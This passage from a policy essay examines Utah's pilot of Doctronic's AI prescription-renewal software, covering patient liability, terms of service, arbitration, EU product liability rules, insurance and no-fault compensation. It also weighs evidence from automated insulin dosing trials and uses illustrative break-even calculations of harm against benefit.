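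Because each defendant pays only its own share, the patient in the first column would lose $180,000 if Doctronic went bankrupt.

Doctronic's *Terms of Service* specify New York law. Under that law, a patient who is 50% at fault still receives half of their losses, or $150,000 in the last column. However, this clause covers the terms themselves, and a court might apply Utah law to an injury in Utah.

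Doctronic's terms could make a patient repay the company's costs if a claim arises because the patient knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information. That is reasonable when somebody lies to get a drug. But the same clause covers any "material breach" of the terms, and another clause forbids users to provide "false or incorrect information", with no exception for honest mistakes. Doctronic could argue that a patient who forgot to mention taking ibuprofen had breached the terms. The argument would probably fail, because the terms don't let the company charge patients for its own negligence, but an explicit exception for honest mistakes would remove the threat.

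### Damages, arbitration and insurance

Doctronic's agreement with Utah does not itself limit a harmed patient's legal remedies. But the patient also accepts the company's terms of service, a separate contract that can limit those remedies.

In the March 2026 commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello criticized the company for disclaiming liability in its terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found in May that the company asserted it could not be liable for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The patient with the ulcer would have received at most $200 for losses of $300,000. The office proposed removing these limits for renewals.

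In August, Jaiswal and colleagues reported that Doctronic's terms capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required arbitration. By late November, Doctronic had lifted the $200 cap for Utah renewals. Its terms for these renewals now also refer to a physician–patient relationship established through the renewal service, which should make it easier to prove that someone owed the patient a duty of care.

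A new cap has replaced the old one. Doctronic's total liability for such claims cannot exceed the limits of the insurance that it or its physicians' group carries, but the clause gives no dollar figure. If the policy paid at most $1 million and one faulty update injured ten patients who each lost $300,000, they might have to share $1 million for losses of $3 million. The terms still exclude indirect and punitive damages as far as the law allows, so the company could dispute claims for lost business income, for example.

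Patients must also take most disputes to a private arbitrator, one patient at a time. They can opt out by sending a letter to San Francisco within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. The patient with the ulcer registered three months before the disputed renewal, so the deadline has probably passed. Arbitration can be quicker than a trial, but it produces no public precedent. If patients harmed by software always go to arbitration, courts may never answer the questions Mello raised.

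The patient might be able to escape the arbitration clause. Utah requires, among other things, that arbitration agreements between patients and health care providers come with written explanations and a period in which the patient can withdraw. A court would have to decide whether Doctronic is a health care provider under these rules, and whether federal arbitration law overrides them.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic's malpractice policy holds its software to the same standard of accountability as a physician. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this coverage may influence how courts assign responsibility. That is possible, but the policy is a contract between Doctronic and its insurer. It can ensure there is money to pay a judgment without requiring a court to find the company liable.

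### Getting hold of the record

To prove any of this, the patient needs a record of the conversation. If the company's copy is missing or incomplete, the case depends on the patient's memory of what they typed before a serious illness. A useful record would include the full transcript, the pharmacy data the software retrieved, the software version, and the rules it checked.

Utah has exempted Doctronic's software from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. This is the hardest of the concessions to justify, because software can easily record its own conversations. The company promised in its proposal to log every decision point, and its current terms say it will keep legally required renewal records even after a patient's account is closed. Federal privacy law, which generally gives patients a right to copies of their health records, also still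 applies under the agreement. A patient may therefore get the transcript anyway, though perhaps only after a dispute over which records that right covers.

A log does not fully explain a decision either. MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice, but a language model can give a sensible reason for renewing apixaban that had little to do with how it reached its answer. An investigator would learn more by rerunning the conversation many times on the same version of the software, with and without the mention of dark stools, to see whether the outcome changes. This is possible only if the company keeps old versions.

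### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes several of these difficulties for the patient. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet.

If the same injury happened in Lyon, involving software sold there under the new rules, the patient would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once the patient had presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refused, the court would presume the software was defective.

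The court would also presume a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is very complex and the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the court would presume whichever is in question once the patient shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. In the ulcer case, the transcript with the words "dark stools" might be all the evidence the patient needs.

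| | Utah | EU, under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unsettled | Yes |
| Can the company limit its liability in its terms? | It has tried to | No, for claims under the directive |
| Who pays if several companies are liable for the same damage? | Each pays its own share | The patient can claim the full amount from any of them |
| What if a later update causes the defect? | Unsettled | The maker is liable if it controlled the update |

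The patient's own fault can still reduce the compensation. The directive also covers only makers and others who supply the product, so claims against a doctor or a careless clinic depend on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

The presumptions may discourage some companies from offering such software in Europe. But they apply only after the patient has produced some evidence. It makes sense to put the burden of explaining what the software did on the company, because it has the logs and is usually the only party that can find out.

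### The responsibility gap

Legal liability determines who pays, but people also want to know who was to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody is to blame for the harm some machines cause. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully predict its behaviour, and its users cannot control it. Blaming either group would therefore be unfair, yet society is unlikely to give up such machines.

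A common reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the exact result. A dog's owner does not know whom the dog will bite, but can still be at fault for letting it run loose. By the same reasoning, a company that releases software knowing it sometimes makes strange mistakes is responsible for that choice. Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines.

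The ulcer case supports the reply. Nobody could have predicted this particular conversation, but bleeding is the best-known danger of a blood thinner, and the state's office had listed the questions to ask. Matthias's argument would fit better if an update caused a fault that careful testing could not have found. Even then, the gap would concern only blame, because a product liability rule can make the company pay without blaming anyone, and the company can still correct the software.

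### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes nearly the opposite problem, in which a person gets too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Automation had left them little practice at doing so in such conditions, but public accounts focused on their mistakes.

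The doctor named on the prescription is an obvious person to blame when the system harms a patient. The patient sees that name on the bottle, though the doctor may never have heard of them. Utah has shielded such doctors from discipline but not from malpractice claims.

Sometimes, however, the operator deserves the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone. Holding a person answerable can also make them more careful. Both points are convincing only if the person has a real chance to prevent the harm. A physician who reads "dark stools" in the transcript and approves the renewal should answer for that decision. If the software attaches a physician's name automatically, the physician should answer for agreeing to that arrangement and for any protocol they approved, and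 the company should answer for the rest.

### Who should pay

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorized. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind it, argues that the maker of an autonomous system should accept liability for its errors as long as clinics use it as intended, and the company carries malpractice insurance to cover that liability. The American Medical Association took a similar position in 2019. The main reason to hold the maker liable is that a family doctor who orders the test cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to check the result.

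That reasoning is even stronger for Doctronic, since no clinician checks the decision. But while IDx-DR has the photograph it needs, a prescribing program may lack a blood test that somebody else failed to pass on, and its maker might object to paying for a clinic's mistake. A fair solution is for the maker to pay the patient in full and then recover the clinic's share, so that the patient doesn't have to pursue the other parties.

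A maker's liability helps the patient only if the maker can pay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says companies must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause, only a general requirement to have enough financial resources. Letting a young company insure itself is also risky, because a fault that injures many patients may also bankrupt the company.

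The insurance also has to cover claims made after a pilot ends. Malpractice policies commonly cover only claims that patients make while the policy is in force. Patients in Utah generally have two years from discovering an injury to sue, but no more than four years from the treatment. If a company cancelled its policy and left the state after a 12-month pilot, later claims could be uncovered. Utah should require cover for four years after the last prescription renewal and publish the policy limits.

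Compulsory insurance would also give companies a reason to exclude dangerous drugs. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, so one injury like the one in the ulcer case would use up its income from 75,000 renewals. If blood thinners caused such an injury more than once in 75,000 renewals, insuring each renewal would cost more than the fee.

With no-fault compensation, the patient would not have to prove that anybody did wrong. New Zealand has such a scheme for injuries from medical treatment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensation. Denmark pays if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury, which would cover the patient with the ulcer. The United States has a federal fund for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

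| Remedy | What the patient must prove | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's liability | An error by the software that caused the injury | The maker | Worthless if the maker is bankrupt |
| Compulsory insurance | The same, since insurance changes only who pays | The maker's insurer | Limits and gaps in cover |
| No-fault fund | That the treatment caused an injury the scheme covers | All companies, through a levy | Less pressure to fix faults |

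The Utah legislature could provide some compensation for harmed patients without creating a fund. The state's AI law already lists restitution to users as a possible term of a sandbox agreement, according to National Law Review, but Doctronic's agreement doesn't include it. The state could require a company to pay a patient's medical bills promptly whenever an independent physician finds that the software should have escalated the case, and leave larger losses to the courts.

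A full no-fault fund would make more sense once many companies prescribe with software. At 75 cents per renewal, 400,000 renewals would pay for one $300,000 injury. A levy that rose with each company's record of injuries would press companies to fix their faults, but telling a dangerous system from an unlucky one would take far more cases than Doctronic's software has handled so far.

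## Weighing time, cost and access against harm

Patients as a whole would be worse off if prescribing software caused more harm than it prevented, even if a levy compensated those who were injured. Supporters expect the software to save clinicians' time, lower fees, shorten waits, prevent gaps in treatment and reach people who have no doctor nearby. Utah has published almost no measurements of these benefits.

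About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about things like round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists. The figures published since then cover requests, approvals and disagreements with physicians. They don't show whether anybody got medicine sooner or missed fewer doses. AP reported in July that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026.

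### The claimed gains

Prescription renewals take up a lot of doctors' time, and much of that work is unpaid. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that nobody reimburses the work created when a patient emails to ask for a renewal. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told AP that automating routine tasks could let each doctor manage thousands more patients.

The pilot has not come close to that. Its software completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. If a doctor needs two minutes for an ordinary refill, those renewals would have taken at most 20 hours. Doctors have also had to approve each renewal, so the software has saved even less time.

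Even without prior review, the software could take up more of doctors' time than it saves, because it escalates 28% of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that an escalated case takes a doctor ten minutes and that doctors spend five minutes reviewing each renewal in a 10% sample. For 1,000 requests, they would then spend about 53 hours on escalations and sampled reviews, compared with 33 hours if they cleared every request themselves at two minutes each. The software would save time only if it escalated fewer than about 16% of requests. But if every patient would otherwise have needed a 15-minute appointment, doctors would spend 250 hours without the software, and it would save most of that time.

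Doctors can also save time without software by writing longer prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal, in its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, cites a 2024 American Medical Association article whose headline claims that annual refills can save physicians two hours a day. Year-long prescriptions work only for patients who have a doctor and whose treatment can safely go unchecked for a year.

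Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which Becker's Hospital Review describes as a temporary fee that is likely to change as the service grows. A video visit with one of the company's doctors costs $39. A patient who renews one drug every 90 days would pay about $16 a year for the software. A patient who renews three drugs every 30 days would pay about $144 a year, although a single video visit might have renewed all three for several months.

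Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, and a dermatologist's visit costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay (2026). Custom-mixed medicines cost about $50 a month. A year of the app and a custom-mixed cream would cost about $660, more than two dermatologist visits at $300 each, though patients who see a dermatologist also have to buy their medicine.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suggested that software could cut a wait of weeks or months to minutes. The longer wait is for a first appointment with a new doctor, and patients who already have a doctor can often send a message instead. Utah has not published how long Doctronic's patients wait, and patients whose requests the software escalates may have to wait again for a doctor.

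The largest claim is about lapses in treatment. The memorandum cites estimates that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicine as prescribed, and that these lapses cost $100 billion to $300 billion. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Taken at face value, that would be 37,500 deaths a year. But Pavelle's definition of friction includes being unable to afford the medicine, and a $4 renewal doesn't lower the price of the medicine. It also doesn't help people who forget their tablets or stop taking them because of side effects.

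The 125,000 figure may also reflect more than the effect of missed tablets, because people who skip them differ from other patients in many ways. In 1980 results from the Coronary Drug Project, a heart disease trial, 15% of the men who took their placebo reliably died within five years, compared with 28% of those who did not. A placebo can't have caused that difference, so the reliable patients must have been healthier or more careful to begin with. Preventing missed doses will therefore save fewer lives than a simple comparison of the two groups suggests.

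The case for better access is stronger. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal, and some have no providers at all. The roughly 22% of adults without a primary care provider have the most to gain, but the published results do not show how many of them use the service.

### Automated insulin dosing

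Insulin dosing offers better evidence that automation can help. Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day, and somebody has to adjust the dose in steps until their morning glucose is on target. Clinics usually do this at appointments three to six months apart, so a patient who needs seven changes could wait almost two years for the right dose.

In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues randomly assigned 32 patients at Stanford clinics to usual care or to a smart speaker that adjusted their insulin dose. A clinician first chose each patient's starting dose, glucose target and rules for changing the dose. Every day, the patient told the speaker their glucose level and how much insulin they had taken. The software then applied the rules to set the next dose, without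 a clinician approving the change.

| Over eight weeks | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with glucose under control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as prescribed, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average clinic visits for diabetes | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

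The gain in glucose control is large for such a small trial. The figure for insulin taken is less reliable, because a patient who injected a dose but forgot to record it would seem to have missed it. Nobody had severe low glucose, but 16 patients over eight weeks are far too few to show that it is rare. The two groups saw clinicians equally often, so the trial can't show what happens when software replaces visits. One of its authors, Sharif Vakili, now runs Updoc, which sells a similar product.

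The software applied standard rules, so it probably did better because it changed the dose more often, and a nurse who phoned every few days might have done as well. A 2025 trial by Ying and colleagues supports this explanation. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025), the trial compared a machine learning system with senior endocrinologists in 149 hospital patients over five days. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, a difference that could easily be chance. Automated dosing therefore did much better than occasional appointments, but only about as well as attentive experts. Doctors accepted 98.9% of the system's recommendations, so the trial did not test software working alone.

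Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reviewed seven randomized trials, including those two. They found no increase in severe low glucose or other serious harm, but the trials were small and short, and one had only six participants.

Other studies had similar results but are harder to interpret. UVA Health's *New Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* describes a 16-week trial in which 30 people adjusted their own insulin. Time in the target range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% among those who received weekly advice from an algorithm, and from 50.2% to 55.3% among the others. The algorithm's users also had a continuous glucose monitor, which may explain part of the difference. In *Web-Based, Algorithm-Guided Insulin Titration in Insulin-Treated Type 2 Diabetes*,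 average glycated haemoglobin fell from 8.6% to 7.4% in 25 patients over 24 weeks, but the study had no comparison group.

Clinicians still set the limits in Updoc's product, since the FDA's summary describes a treatment plan that a health care provider writes for each patient. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (2026) announces that MODI, a newer app, advises patients on their doses without a clinician choosing the initial settings or approving each change. The announcement includes no trial results, so Nayak's trial, in which clinicians chose the settings, is only indirect evidence for MODI.

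It is weaker evidence still for prescription renewals, which have no daily reading to correct a bad dose.

### What patients may lose

Without a renewal appointment, patients can lose both a doctor's judgment on the prescription and a chance to have new problems found. The American College of Physicians' *Joint letter to chair of Utah MLB* describes refill requests as opportunities to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. Alan Smith of Utah's medical board told AP that patients' histories or circumstances have often changed when they return after six months.

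This loss occurs only if the patient would otherwise have had an appointment. A doctor who approves refills from a queue does not take the patient's blood pressure either. Doctronic also requires periodic visits, which limits how long a problem can go unnoticed. A clinic that refuses to renew prescriptions without an appointment will find more problems among the patients who come, but some of the others will run out of medicine.

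Software can also repeat one fault across many patients. The number of people affected before anybody notices is roughly:

renewals per day × share affected × days until discovery

Doctronic now handles about two renewals a day. At that rate, a fault that affects 1% of renewals and lasts 30 days would probably affect one patient or none. At 10,000 renewals a day, the same fault would affect 3,000. To limit that to 30, the company would have to find the fault in about seven hours. A monthly report to the state is therefore tolerable for a small pilot but much too slow for a national service.

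An average error rate can hide this danger. Suppose doctors make 1,000 wrong renewals in every 100,000, month after month. Software might make only 500 in most months but 5,500 in one month out of ten, after a bad update. Its average would also be 1,000, but hospitals would have to treat the injuries from 5,500 wrong renewals at about the same time. However, the company could find all the affected patients in its records, which is much harder when the same number of mistakes is spread over hundreds of doctors.

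The formulary is a simple example of a choice that applies to everybody at once. The heart rhythm drug flecainide was on the original list for every patient in the state, and when the state removed it, the protection also applied to all of them.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. Nayak's trial enrolled only English speakers, and Ying's took place only in Chinese hospitals. Utah's office plans to study the effects on particular groups but had not collected those data by its early update. Help in several languages is a benefit only if the software interprets symptoms equally well in all of them.

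Suppose the system makes serious errors in 0.5% of renewals for English speakers and 3% for Spanish speakers, who make up a tenth of its users. The overall rate of serious errors would be 0.75%, which looks fairly good. Among 600 renewals, only about 60 would be for Spanish speakers, and there is a 16% chance that none of them would contain a serious error. Utah would need to review extra cases from small groups to find such a difference.

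### A break-even calculation

The software prevents some harm by avoiding lapses and causes some by renewing drugs that a patient should no longer take. It breaks even on serious harm when:

extra wrong renewals = lapses prevented × harm per lapse ÷ harm per wrong renewal

"Extra" means compared with what would have happened without the software. All the inputs here are invented, because nobody has measured them for Doctronic. Suppose that the service prevents a lapse in 5% of requests, that 1 lapse in 1,000 causes serious harm, and that 1 wrong renewal in 100 does:

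0.05 × 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.005

The service would therefore cause as many serious injuries as it prevents if it raised the rate of wrong renewals by 0.5 percentage points. In 100,000 requests, it would prevent 5,000 lapses and so five serious injuries, while the 500 extra wrong renewals would cause five others.

The break-even point doubles if either the number of lapses prevented or the harm per lapse doubles, and it halves if the harm per wrong renewal doubles. The input with the widest range of plausible values therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time.

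| Input | Values tried | Break-even point, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in which the service prevents a lapse | 1% to 20% | 0.1 to 2 |
| Lapses that cause serious harm | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.05 to 5 |
| Wrong renewals that cause serious harm | 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 to 5 |

With these ranges, the harm per lapse matters most. It varies so much because missing a hay fever tablet does little harm, while missing a dose of an epilepsy drug can cause a seizure.

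In practice, the two kinds of harm often rise together. For a blood thinner, perhaps 1 lapse in 200 and 1 wrong renewal in 20 would cause serious harm, and the break-even point would again be 0.5 points. For an epilepsy drug, with rates of 1 in 100 for lapses and 1 in 200 for wrong renewals, it would be 10 points. For an anti-inflammatory painkiller that is safe to stop but can cause stomach bleeding, with rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, it would be 0.005 points, or 1 renewal in 20,000. A safety standard that suits one of these drugs would be far too strict or too lax for another.

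The calculation leaves out skipped visits. If 100 of every 1,000 renewals replaced an appointment, and 1 in 20 of those appointments would have revealed a new problem, doctors would miss five problems, which equals the number of extra wrong renewals at the break-even point. However, most new problems can probably wait for the next visit.

It also leaves out money. Suppose the service prevents no lapses, has a wrong-renewal rate 0.5 percentage points higher than doctors do, and saves each patient $35 compared with a video visit. For every 20,000 renewals, it would cause one extra serious injury and save patients a total of $700,000, which is more than the $300,000 that the patient with the bleeding ulcer lost. But one patient would bear the injury while the other 19,999 each saved $35, which is hard to defend unless the injured patient receives compensation.

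### What the patient would have done otherwise

The same software can be harmful for one patient and helpful for another, because the number of lapses it prevents depends on what the patient would have done without it. The number of wrong renewals it adds also depends on this, because doctors make mistakes too. The next table uses the original figures for harm and invented figures for everything else.

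| Without the software | Lapses it prevents | Wrong renewals without it | Wrong renewals at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt doctor with the patient's chart | 0.5% | 1% | 1.05% |
| A busy doctor clearing a refill queue | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| A month's wait for an appointment | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| No care | 80% | None | 8% |

Physicians flagged at least 2.2% of Doctronic's renewals over safety. If all of those renewals were wrong, the software would do more harm than good for patients in the first two rows and more good than harm for those in the last two. Some of the flags may have been minor, but the physicians could also have missed errors that the transcript did not show. Pharmacists' emergency refills would also reduce the software's added benefit, because they already prevent some lapses among people waiting for an appointment.

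Nearly all of the benefit may go to a minority of users. If four in five users can see a doctor promptly and one in five has no care, then by the figures in the table, about 98% of the lapses that the software prevents would be in the smaller group. The other users would gain convenience, but the software would decide their treatment with less information than their own doctor has.

Doctronic could easily ask each patient how they would get the medicine without the service. Utah's office has proposed something similar, which would require patients who decline to share their records or speak to a doctor to give a reason, such as not having a previous provider. Patients may answer carelessly, but even rough answers would replace the least certain assumption about who benefits.

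### Fairness between patients

The fairness argument for the software starts with people who have no care now. The state argues in its memorandum that requiring a full health record would shut many of them out, and it cites national estimates that about 10% to 25% of adults have no primary care provider. A better service for people with insurance does little for an uninsured person who has run out of blood pressure tablets.

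A cheaper program can sometimes work as well as a human service. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* summarizes a 2025 trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues in 368 adults with prediabetes, a condition that often leads to type 2 diabetes. After a year, 31.7% of those with an AI lifestyle coach and 31.9% of those with a human coach had met a combined goal for weight, exercise and blood glucose. However, bad advice from a lifestyle coach is much less dangerous than a wrong prescription.

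The opposing argument is that people with money will keep their doctors while everyone else gets software. The software would also have the least information about the patients who rely on it most, since someone who has not seen a doctor for three years has no recent kidney test to share. Escalation helps these patients only if they can afford the resulting appointment, which at Doctronic's ordinary price of $39 would cost almost ten times as much as the renewal. The office's memorandum proposes offering a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit. Offering one after every escalation would remove much of the unfairness.

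A cheap service can also make the alternatives worse. If insurers stopped paying for renewal visits because software costs $4, patients who now see a doctor would lose that choice. Rural clinics might lose the income from simple appointments that helps keep them open for difficult ones. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list risks that people raised in consultations, including difficult transitions for rural systems and patients bypassing providers they trust. Neither Utah nor Doctronic has published evidence that this is happening, and two renewals a day are too few to have had much effect.

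Supporters compare the software with the care that poor and rural patients get today, while critics compare it with the care that everybody should get. The software could improve on today's care and still fall short of what patients should get. If a patient has no clinician, it makes little sense to withhold a reasonably safe prescription renewal because a doctor's visit would be better. But that reasoning does not justify an insurer or a state taking visits away from patients who already have them.
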